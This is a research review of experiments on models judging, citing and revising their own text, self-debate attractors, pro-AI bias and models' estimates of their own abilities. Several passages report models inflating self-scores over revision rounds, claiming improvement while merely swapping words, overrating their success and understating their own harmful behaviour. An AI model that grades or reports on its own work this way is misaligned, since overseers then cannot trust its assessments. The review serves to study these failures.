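A score is less independent when a model assigns it. HAPO uses a model from a different company to grade the answers, but supplies a reference answer for each question. If the same model writes the prompt and judges the results without a reference, the score is no longer independent, and an increase may reflect only that model's preferences. Singhal and colleagues hope to extend their method to open-ended tasks graded by a model, where this problem could arise.

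In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied prompt revision for a model that acts as a judge. Companies use model judges to rate chatbots' behaviour, and such judges also help rate AI capabilities. A judge that once agreed with people may stop doing so as the conversations change, so PromptOps repeatedly revises the judge's prompt.

The feedback came from human ratings in FairBotBench, a dataset of 600 German and English shopping conversations rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. A model judge, either GPT-5.4-nano or Gemma 4, rated 500 turns of conversation in sequence. Software compared each rating with the average human rating and retuned the judge's prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. In one tuning method, a larger model wrote 12 new scoring guides, and software kept the best-scoring guide among those 12 and the current one. Other methods used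 GEPA or chose example conversations to put in the prompt.

The researchers changed the mix of conversations after turn 214. The following figures are the reductions in the judge's error compared with the original prompt, in runs where low human ratings came first. A negative figure means the tuned prompt did worse.

| Judge and tuning method | Before the change | Just after it | After the next retuning | Last 83 turns |
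|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, new scoring guides | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| Gemma 4, new scoring guides | 59.2% | −11.0% | 16.0% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA and chosen examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4, chosen examples | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |

The scoring guides helped most before the change and were worse than no tuning just after it. Gemma 4 with chosen examples gained less at first but lost almost nothing. Kleinkop and colleagues think the guides had become specialised to the earlier conversations, but do not claim to have proved overfitting. Each figure is a median of only three runs.

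Further human ratings exposed the problem and helped correct it, since the software needed them to measure its error. When the researchers retuned in response to recent errors instead of on a fixed schedule, the overall error for one scoring-guide method fell from 0.53 to 0.47 points on the five-point scale in the most responsive setting.

In the experiment, a human rating arrived immediately after every turn. Real feedback would be slower, sparser and more disputed, and a company might fill the gaps with ratings from another model. The loop would then tune the judge to match that model's ratings instead of people's.

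## Experiments in which models judge, cite and repeat their own text

Without an outside score, a self-revision loop relies on the model's evaluation of its own text. Researchers have studied this evaluation in loops where the text is a translation, web article or debate, usually with the same instructions in every round. Models may well treat their own prompts the same way. But a rewritten prompt also changes how the model behaves in the next round, which these experiments do not test.

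### Models that grade their own revisions

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate or choose its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. Xu and colleagues tested for it in six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, on translation, mathematics and a writing task. Each model revised its answers using its own feedback, as in *Self-Refine*, for up to ten rounds. It kept a revision only if it scored the revision higher than the previous text, a rule that many prompt loops also use.

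A translation lost one point for each minor error and five for each major one, with a minimum score of −25. Comparing each model's scores for its own translations from Yoruba with the graduate student's scores shows how many points the model overrated itself by.

| Model | First translation | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

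The student found no measurable improvement in the translations, so the gap grew because the models raised their own scores. When translating a sentence about four-month-old mice, GPT-4 wrote "four rats". Its revisions changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but kept "four rats". This is the translation mentioned earlier, which GPT-4 first scored −11, as the human did, and ended up scoring as perfect.

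The revisions made the translations more fluent and easier to understand, but no more accurate, according to scores from software that rates writing. A revised prompt could similarly read better without working better, and a human reviewer might not notice the difference.

In the writing task, models had to include about 30 given words in a short text. GPT-3.5 included them all in about 2% of its first texts and about 20% by the fifth round, but its own estimate rose faster. GPT-4 started at about 40%, but it overrated its early texts more than GPT-3.5 did. Xu and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 left out only a few words, and a few missing words are harder to notice than many. A nearly complete prompt might be hard to criticise for the same reason.

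### How much of this is self-preference

A model can overrate its own work more each round even if it doesn't prefer its own text, because keeping the highest-scoring version also favors versions that scored too high by chance. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect when three open models each wrote several translations and picked the best. LLaMA 2 overrated its choice by 8.8 points when it had one translation to choose from and by 20.9 when it had 32. Over the same range, the overrating rose from 12.4 to 18.5 points for Mixtral and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeek.

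Selection alone could produce increases of this size. Suppose a judge has no bias, but its random errors have a standard deviation of five points. If it scores 32 equally good translations and picks the highest-scoring one, it will overrate its choice by about 10 points on average.

Another of their experiments is better evidence of self-preference because it involved no selection. Madlad400, a separate translation system, translated 100 Yoruba sentences, and GPT-4 and Gemini scored the translations lower than they deserved. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini then each paraphrased the translations in their own style, without trying to improve them. The paraphrases were worse, but the models treated them as improvements, so all three became more biased in favour of the text.

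Models might favor fluent text in general rather than their own. To rule that out, each model would also have to score paraphrases written by the other two. The distinction matters less within a loop, because a fluent but inaccurate revision is favored either way. It matters more when choosing a judge, because a second model would help if each model favors its own style, but not if all models favor fluency.

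Outside feedback made a large difference. InstructScore, a model with access to a correct translation, marked the location, type and severity of each error but did not supply the correction. All three translating models improved over five rounds with this feedback. In the mouse example, the human score for GPT-4's translation rose from −11 to −2 and then −1. GPT-4 could evidently fix the sentence once its errors were marked. However, a critic of disputed forecasts about AI has no correct version to consult.

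The LLaMA 2 model with 70 billion parameters stopped becoming more biased after the fifth round, while the versions with 7 and 13 billion continued. Current models may therefore judge their own output better than the old models in this study, but a trend within one model family on one language pair is weak evidence for that.

### Models that cite their own articles

Newer models also seem to give extra weight to their own text when they use it as a source. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question using documents that a search tool finds.

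The experiment began with 1,019 questions and the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for them. In each round, a model answered a question ten times using the references it had. It then expanded one answer into an online article, with instructions not to change the answer, and the article became a reference for the next round. In one version, the new article replaced an original reference. In another, it joined a growing pool that the model searched. In the most extreme version, ten answers became articles and replaced all the originals at once.

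Some questions required a comparison of named things, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" Druck and Smith counted these as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. They counted more general questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. By these definitions, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) collapsed.

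| Use of the model's articles | Model | Comparisons collapsed: start | Comparisons collapsed: end | General questions collapsed: start | General questions collapsed: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all references each round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace one reference each round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Replace one reference each round | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% | 80% | 7% | 69% |
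| Replace one reference each round | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 92% | 11% | 98% |
| Add to a searchable pool | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |
| Add to a searchable pool | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 74% | 8% | 83% |

Replacing one of the five to ten references with GPT-5.2 Chat's first article raised the share of collapsed comparison questions from 3% to 23%. Replacing every reference raised it only slightly further, to 29%. When Druck and Smith added no self-written articles, the answers varied as usual and did not collapse.

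The model also cited its own articles far more than other references. When one of its articles competed with the originals, the article's citation rate was 38.9%, compared with 7.4% for originals written by people and 9.4% for originals that GPTZero, a detection program, classed as AI-generated. So AI authorship in general explains little of the difference.

Self-written references kept an advantage after Druck and Smith accounted for differences in measured quality. GPT-5.2 scored every reference on eight qualities and rated the model's articles higher on most of them, particularly on how directly they answered the question. Among references with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the rates were 38.2% for 75 self-written references and 13.3% for 118 originals. The advantage of being self-written was 26 percentage points in a regression that adjusted for all eight scores.

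That is good evidence that quality is not the whole explanation, but it does not establish self-preference. The model wrote each article from its own answer to the same question, after reading the other references. The article could therefore support nearly every point the model was about to make, while an original might support only a few. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they cannot separate a preference for the content from a preference for the style. They suggest testing whether one model cites another's articles too often, and adding an article that gives a different answer.

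### Collapse without a favoured conclusion

A model can converge on one answer even if it didn't favour that answer at the start. Druck and Smith illustrate this with a die. If ten rolls include no twos, and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a two again. A fair die has a 16% chance of losing any given number this way in the first round. If the rolling and reweighting are repeated, eventually only one number remains. Over many experiments, each number would be the last one left equally often, so the process has no directional bias.

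Chance also affected the answers. In nine runs of the question about Twitch streamers, a different set of names survived each time. In one run of a question about video games, *Half-Life* was in all ten answers at the start and in none by the end. If the loops had been returning to a fixed prior, repeated runs of the same question should have ended with similar answers.

The model's initial preferences also mattered. Names that appeared in all the first answers dropped out only about 7–10% of the time, while those that appeared in few of them dropped out very often. The loop therefore mostly kept the names the model favored most strongly, and early chance determined which of the others survived. This looks more like entrenchment than a return to the prior, because names that became more common in the first few rounds stayed that way.

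A prompt loop could behave similarly if the model saves notes between rounds and reads them alongside its sources. The model might then give more weight to its own summary of the evidence than to the evidence itself, and wording it chose by chance in an early round might become permanent. Agreement among the last ten answers of a single run would therefore be a poor reason for confidence in them.

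The simulations never added new outside sources after the first round, so they do not test whether a steady supply of evidence would prevent collapse. They suggest that web search is not enough to prevent it if the results are the model's own work. GPTZero classed 38.9% of the references that ChatGPT cited for these questions in January 2026 as AI-generated or mixed, and 42.7% in June. The tool did not identify which model had written them, and such detectors make mistakes.

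Druck and Smith left out questions with a single correct answer, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether collapse makes answers wrong. A list of favourite streamers, for example, can lose variety without becoming false. Losing the less common answers would be more serious on a disputed question about AI, because those answers may be the only sign that the question is disputed.

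The results also depend on how the researchers set up the loop. After 68 preliminary experiments, they avoided several choices that sped up collapse, such as using the raw answers as references, but they did not try instructions designed to preserve disagreement. Both researchers work at Graphite Growth, which has a tool for tracking prompts, so the company may have a commercial interest in how AI systems choose sources.

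### Models that reword the same text

When a model repeats a task on its own output, the instructions affect how far the text drifts. In the telephone-game experiments described earlier, Perez and colleagues told models to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. The more open-ended tasks produced stronger attractors. An instruction to make a prompt "better" is also open-ended, so prompts revised this way may converge more than texts that a model only rephrases.

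The attractor was also stronger for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) than for length. Companies train models to avoid such language, so one would expect most chains to move in the same direction. But the four properties the researchers measured did not include a text's conclusions, and a text can become more positive in tone without making a stronger claim.

The texts after many rounds also often differed significantly from those after the first. Checking a prompt after one revision may therefore be a poor guide to how it will turn out after many.

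Models that repeatedly paraphrase a text tend to alternate between two versions. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences and paragraphs 15 times. They compared each version with the one two rounds before, using edit distance, the share of the text that would have to change to turn one version into the other. Their score is 1 minus the average distance, so a model that alternates perfectly scores 1. On English sentences, GPT-4o scored 0.81, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Llama 3 70B 0.60.

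In one example, the original sentence described the filibuster as a way to stop 51 senators "from steamrolling the opposition". GPT-4o-mini's rewrites kept the main claim but lost the vivid verb. By the seventh round, the model was calling the filibuster a "safeguard" against "dominating the minority". In the next round it changed these phrases to "protection" and "overpowering the minority", and in the round after that it changed them back.

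Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to the reversibility of the task. If one sentence is a good paraphrase of another, the second is also a good paraphrase of the first, so a model told to reword a sentence can do so by restoring the earlier wording. When they also showed the model the earlier version, it cycled among three versions.

Two of their other tasks, repeatedly polishing a paragraph and repeatedly clarifying it, are closer to prompt revision. They scored 0.86 and 0.83, slightly above the 0.80 for paraphrasing paragraphs. A model told to polish its prompt might therefore swap the same words back and forth and report progress each time. The pattern should be weaker when a revision removes something, because a deleted instruction that the model no longer sees cannot be restored as a synonym easily can.

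The cycles were hard to break. They continued when the researchers chose one of four paraphrasing prompts at random each round, and when they alternated among GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73. An instruction to vary the grammar helped more, but versions two rounds apart still differed by 33% on average, compared with 68% for direct paraphrases.

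Part of the effect came from the rule for choosing which paraphrase to pass on. In the main experiments, the model wrote ten paraphrases each round and kept the one it assigned the highest probability. Choosing one at random weakened the cycles and lost little of the meaning. Similarly, in the theoretical chains, learners who always pick the most likely hypothesis amplify a bias that sampling would only preserve.

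Alternating between models did not break the pattern either, so having another company's model do every second revision may not prevent a loop from settling. The score measures repeated wording, not whether all the models would reach the same conclusion. The models that cycled most strongly also tended to preserve the original meaning best.

### Models that debate themselves

Debates test more directly whether a loop moves a model toward a particular conclusion. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models discuss 20 controversial topics, such as the death penalty, school uniforms and the four-day working week. A model talked either to a copy of itself for 20 turns (self-play) or to a different model (mixed play). One participant usually argued for the proposal and the other against, but in some self-play discussions neither had a side.

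Ko and Geiping embedded the replies and found that each model's self-play conversations started in a shared region and ended in a region characteristic of that model. This also happened when the participants had no assigned side, and repeated runs of selected settings reached similar regions.

They describe these regions as independent of the topic, but the evidence for that is weaker. Before comparing the conversations, they subtracted each topic's average embedding from the replies on that topic. This removed much of the difference between topics, so the conversations were unlikely to group by topic. Even so, between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank for three models and grew for five, and in the appendix they call the endpoints "topic-dependent".

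One of Ko and Geiping's measures can also indicate separation where there is none. It takes the average squared distance between a model's endings and those of the nearest other model, then divides this by the spread of the first model's endings. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as separation. However, the distance between two groups includes the spread within each group, so two models with the same distribution of endings would score 2. Four of the eight models in that analysis scored less than 2.

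The repeated runs and the discussions without sides are better evidence that each model has its own typical ending. In a clustering test, endings also grouped by model more than chance would explain, but the score was only 0.07, where 1 means perfect separation.

The regions seem to reflect habits of speech more than opinions. GPT-4o mini's discussions turned into mutual thanks, and Nemotron repeated slogans. Claude Haiku increasingly discussed the conversation itself. In one debate, it asked whether the participants had tested their consensus or were just reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight". The two then kept agreeing in more abstract terms, so a request for criticism can evidently become part of the routine without leading to any criticism.

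A judge model also scored hedging (language that expresses uncertainty) at 0.39 in the opening turns and 0.10 in the last ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1. The models had done no research between turns that could justify greater certainty. But thanks and compliments need little hedging, so the models may have stopped making uncertain claims rather than becoming surer of them.

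### Whether the debates changed their conclusions

Ko and Geiping measured opinions separately by asking each participant after every turn how far it agreed with six statements on the topic, on a scale from 1 to 5. In self-play without assigned sides, models settled at different levels of agreement. Grok 4.1 remained more supportive of the proposals, while Claude Haiku stayed below the neutral value of 3. The models did not keep moving toward the extremes, which is direct evidence that talking to itself does not always entrench a model's views.

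The result does not rule out other kinds of bias. If the reported levels are averages over all 20 topics, opposite shifts could cancel out. For example, a model that became more supportive of free college and more opposed to the death penalty might show no overall change. A model that settles at a characteristic level could also be returning to its prior, but testing this would require an unprompted baseline for each topic.

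The system prompt told each participant which view it believed, so the assigned sides work somewhat like opposed seed prompts. In mixed play, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutral from either side. GPT models that began as opponents sometimes became supporters, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. Each model was also reading its partner's arguments for the other side, so the movement toward neutral does not show that the models were returning to their priors.

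The partner also affected style. The distance between two models' endings was on average 23.6% smaller when they talked to each other than when each talked to itself. The influence was often unequal. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way toward its partner's usual ending, while Claude Haiku moved 27%. A second model brought in to criticise a prompt could therefore pull the text toward its own habits, which might look like independent agreement.

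Opinions might move further in prompt revision than they did in these debates. Ko and Geiping's participants kept the same system prompt for all 20 turns, so an instruction to support or oppose a proposal stayed in place. A self-revision loop can soften, strengthen or delete that instruction in any round. None of the 20 topics was about AI, and models may behave differently on a subject that involves them.

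### Loops that do not amplify

In Tacheny's single-model experiments, described earlier, some loops settled and others kept moving, depending on the instructions. The paraphrasing experiments mostly produced alternation. A prompt loop could do any of these, and its instructions often combine several tasks, such as preserving the purpose, fixing weaknesses and making the text more decisive. Preserving the purpose should help keep the prompt stable, but making the text more decisive pushes it in a particular direction.

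Researchers also disagree about what happens when companies retrain models on the models' own output. Druck and Smith recount earlier work on model collapse, in which retrained models lost variety and eventually produced text unlike the original data. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), by contrast, reports little amplification over repeated retraining. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

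Like the retraining experiment described earlier, these results apply to prompt revision only by analogy. The amount of text may also matter. A developer can retrain on a very large sample of outputs, which would preserve many uncommon answers, but a prompt loop may pass on only one prompt and a few test replies. Druck and Smith expected collapse to be more dramatic in RAG because it uses a small number of documents. Prompt loops could lose uncommon answers just as easily, even if retraining turns out to be fairly stable.

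## What models say about AI and about themselves

The direction a loop moves in should depend on what the model already tends to output, whether the loop returns to the model's prior or amplifies it. Predicting that direction for a question about AI therefore requires knowing the model's unsteered answers about AI. Researchers have measured these answers for AI as an industry and for models' predictions about themselves. They have much less evidence on models' answers about what current AI systems in general can do.

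### AI as a career, a subject and an investment

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested 11 models without web search, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked 100 questions such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?", none of which mentioned AI. AI appeared in 75% of the answers, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list of subjects to study or startups to found, but in only 41% of the investment lists.

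AI may well have been a good recommendation, so Trabelsi and colleagues do not count these recommendations as bias. The wording may also have contributed, since every question asked for the best or most promising current options. Trabelsi and colleagues cite other work in which such wording made models recommend AI more often. A loop that revises a prompt to be more decisive could easily add similar words.

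The second experiment compared the models' salary estimates with US government records. The researchers paired AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

The researchers then swapped the titles within 495 pairs and left the other details unchanged. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%, while the AI jobs actually paid 2.7% more. The models therefore overestimated the pay of AI jobs relative to the others by about 7% (1.102 / 1.027 = 1.073). Since the researchers replaced the whole title, part of the effect could come from something else in it, such as a hint of seniority.

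In the third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials US college programmes had awarded in a year. Relative to the real numbers, their estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for similar programmes in other areas of computing. The error for each programme was:

log((1 + estimate) / (1 + actual number))

Adding one makes the measure usable when a programme awarded nothing, as in 209 of the 608 records. It also gives small programmes a lot of weight, because estimating 3 awards instead of 0 counts the same as estimating 399 instead of 99. Among programmes with a record from the previous year, the excess for AI was only 15%. The bias seems to have been larger where the models had less evidence, as the theory of iterated learning predicts.

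All 11 models leaned toward AI in both the salary and the credentials experiments. Using another company's model to revise or judge a prompt would therefore probably not remove this bias. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several causes, including training data that contains enthusiastic text about AI, and system prompts that tell models they are AI assistants, but did not test these explanations.

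These experiments concern the rewards and popularity of AI. A model could overestimate a machine learning engineer's salary and still be accurate about which tasks AI can do.

### Predicting success on difficult tasks

Models have mostly overrated their own work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. The newer Claude models overestimated less than the older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

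In a second experiment, each model was offered nine programming jobs in a row, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The jobs were chosen so that the model could do about half of them. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting jobs at almost the same rate and made roughly nothing. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%.

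Some models corrected their decisions after experiencing failure, but they never fully corrected their estimates. A model that revises its prompt using only its own assessment of the results may never receive this kind of correction.

Barkan and colleagues also asked models to estimate their chance of success after every step of longer programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reasoned at length before acting made no better estimates than the others.

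Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a different pattern on 100 harder tasks. One copy of a model did the programming, and another estimated the chance of success based on either the work so far or the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | After the code was finished |
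|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell during the work and rose again when there was a finished result to review. The fall was about as large on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so it was not a useful warning of failure. The instructions may explain part of the fall, since they told the second copy to look for signs of confusion in the unfinished work. The rise at the end suggests that code that looks complete can restore a model's confidence even when it is wrong. A polished report on AI capabilities might have the same effect on a model that reviews it.

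Rewording the instructions also changed the estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy to find problems before giving a probability, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones. The new wording made the model more pessimistic but no better at telling good code from bad. The other two models' estimates fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones, but those differences could be due to chance. A loop that edits a prompt could therefore shift a model's assessment by ten points or more without making it more informative.

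Agreement between models was a poor check on their predictions. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before any work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Some newer models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared models' predicted and actual success rates on tasks done by typing computer commands. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. All the models lowered their predictions on the harder of two tests, but by less than their success rates fell.

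### Underrating on easy tests

Strong models can also underrate themselves. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models to estimate their accuracy in 20 subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The following models show the range of results.

| Model | Actual accuracy | Average error in its own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | +20.2 points |
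| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | +25.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | −5.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | −22.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | −68.2 points |

All ten models that scored above 88% underrated themselves, and seven of the eight that scored below 83% overrated themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimates averaged about 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options, so it may have misunderstood the question.

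Models may adjust their estimates too little for the difficulty of the task, which would fit both these results and the programming ones. Suppose a model always predicts 75%. It will underrate itself by 18 points on a test where it scores 93%, and overrate itself by 40 points on one where it scores 35%. The tests differ in other ways, so this is only a hypothesis. If it is right, a model that assesses AI will tend to overstate what AI can do at the limit of its abilities, where people most often disagree, and understate what AI does reliably.

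Yin and colleagues also tested whether feedback improved the estimates. Each model answered up to 50 questions per session, and a simulated user commented on the answers, sometimes wrongly or without giving a clear verdict. The model then read the session record and again estimated its accuracy in each subject. For 15 of the 18 models, these estimates were further from the truth than the ones made without a record.

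In a separate test, GPT-5.5's estimates were off by an average of 1.1 points when it received a correct verdict on every answer, and by 28.5 points when 30% of the verdicts were reversed. All 18 models could repeat their accuracy figures exactly when given them. A loop that assesses a model's abilities should therefore give the model scored results, because a record of its own or other people's opinions may make the assessment worse.

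### How much self-knowledge the predictions contain

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether a model knows more about itself than about other systems. They used nine evaluations of behaviour, including one of how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how often each behaviour occurred under different conditions, asked the model to predict these rates, and scored the predictions by correlation, which is 1 when predicted and actual rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

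| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given only a description | 0.04 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Same questions, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

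Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking about AI agents in general. Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at predicting themselves than smaller models were. One of the evaluations tested capability, where the models mostly did poorly on the same subjects, so self-knowledge could add little.

Models gave more favourable answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. Given only a description, they predicted that they would behave harmfully about 15 percentage points less often. They also predicted higher scores on the capability evaluation when asked about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing their main results, so it needs to be replicated, but it suggests that changing "AI systems" to "you" in a prompt, or the reverse, could shift a model's assessment.

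An older result also suggests that models have little special knowledge of their own abilities. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two models to predict which answers were right. Qwen2.5-72B did this better for Llama3-70B's answers than Llama3-70B did, partly because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

Models are also unreliable at predicting how a change to a prompt will affect them. In one example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to an arithmetic question. The answer changed from 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 trials with GPT-5.5 and all 10 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both models had predicted that it would stay the same. Across the benchmark, models showed some but limited skill at such predictions. A model that revises its own prompt without running the new version would rely on this skill.

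### A prior about superhuman AI

Some of the GPT-4 chains in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* concerned AI. The researchers gave GPT-4 a year for the arrival of human-level AI and asked when superhuman AI would follow. As in the lifespan task, a program then picked the next round's value at random, here from the years between 2024 and GPT-4's answer.

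The starting years came from a range that extended to 2200, and the researchers estimated that these chains converged after five rounds. The median final answer was 2042, compared with 2047 in a 2023 survey of AI experts. The same method gave 2045 for reaching zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

However, the method may have produced the date. Suppose GPT-4 always answered that superhuman AI would come nine and a half years after human-level AI. Because the program kept drawing new years between 2024 and the last answer, the chains would settle at a median of about 2042, even if GPT-4 had no view on when human-level AI would arrive. The researchers' interpretation requires GPT-4 to treat each year it receives as a random draw from that range, which they did not check for AI.

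GPT-4 is also an old model, so its answers are a poor guide to what current models would say. Expert opinion can change quickly too. The survey's previous edition, a year earlier, had given 2060.

### Training data that end too early

A model goes into use months or years after its training data end, so the data may contain nothing about the newest AI systems, including the model itself. This gap would counteract the pro-AI bias in its assessments.

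Models seem to treat the end of their training data as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) inferred the year each model treats as current from the verb tenses it associates with different dates. For 13 models, mostly older ones, the inferred year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

Some models also give too early a date for the end of their training data. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, while its developer gave January 2025. Gemma 3 27B gave November 2023, while its developer gave August 2024.

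A model with old training data could greatly underestimate what AI can do. Kaddour and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of task AI agents can complete had doubled every seven months. At that rate, a model that relied on 14-month-old data without adjusting for its age would estimate this length at a quarter of its true value.

No study described here directly tests whether models underrate current AI systems for this reason. The closest measurements are of agents' estimates of how long tasks will take them. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked recent agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for such estimates, and most were too long. People usually underestimate how long they will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports estimates five to ten times too long for tasks that agents carried out.

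The models may underestimate their speed because they learned from descriptions of how long people take, but a habit of giving cautious estimates would produce the same pattern. A model can also underestimate its speed while overestimating its success. For example, an agent can expect to need an hour, finish in ten minutes and wrongly believe it has solved the problem.

Knowing that AI progresses quickly can even lead a model to overcorrect. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.4 had to predict whether any system would score above 90% on a programming test by June 2025. It found scores of about 85% and answered yes, citing the rapid pace of improvement, but the correct answer was no. This single mistake does not show how often models extrapolate too far.

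A better test would have models predict benchmark results published after their training data ends, and record whether the predictions were too high or too low. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had models predict benchmark scores but measured the absolute error, which doesn't show whether a prediction was too high or too low. Running the test with and without web search would also show how much of any underestimate a model can correct by looking things up.

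### Which direction to expect

The likely direction of a model's bias depends on the question.

| Question about AI | Likely error in the model's answer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How well paid or popular is AI work or study? | Too favourable to AI | Fairly strong: same direction in all 11 models |
| Will this model succeed at a difficult task? | Too high | Fairly strong: several studies, mostly of programming |
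| How accurate is this model on a test it finds easy? | Too low | Moderate: one study of 18 models |
| How often does this model behave harmfully? | Too low | Moderate: one study using several evaluations |
| How long will this model take? | Too long | Moderate: two studies |
| What can the newest AI systems do? | Possibly too low without web search | Weak: indirect evidence only |
| When will AI reach a distant milestone? | Unknown | Very weak: one old model |

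These errors occurred in single answers, and none of the studies had a model revise its prompt repeatedly. If repeated revision returns to the model's prior, it should move an assessment toward the error listed in the table. The seed prompt may matter more if revision instead entrenches the starting view.

Many assessments also combine several of these questions. For example, whether AI can automate AI research depends on how often agents succeed at difficult tasks, which models tend to overestimate, and on what the newest systems can do, which models may underestimate. Whether a model's overall answer is too high or too low could depend on which sub-question the prompt emphasises. Anyone running such a loop would therefore need to measure the model's unprompted answer to the exact question, with and without search.

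## Assessments of AI capabilities written by AI

Language models now help produce some of the figures people use to judge AI capabilities. A model can rate finished work, write test questions, or write the report or forecast that people read. A prompt guides the model in each job, and a biased revision of that prompt would cause a different error in each.

| Model's job | What the prompt controls | Error that a slanted revision could cause |
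|---|---|---|
| Rating work | Where one grade ends and the next begins | The measured share changes although the work has not |
| Writing test questions | Which tasks appear, and which answers count as right | Scores rise for the model that wrote the test |
| Writing reports or forecasts | Which question the text answers, and what counts as evidence | The conclusion is surer or more one-sided than the evidence |

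There is no evidence that any of the assessments below used a prompt that a model had revised for itself, but several depend on wording that outsiders cannot see.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In September 2026, Anthropic published three sets of figures about its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One, the R&D Automation Index, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The other two cover oversight of AI agents and use of computing power.

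The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale as running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

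A task can therefore count as one that Claude "leads" even if a person chose the problem, wrote the instruction and supervised the work.

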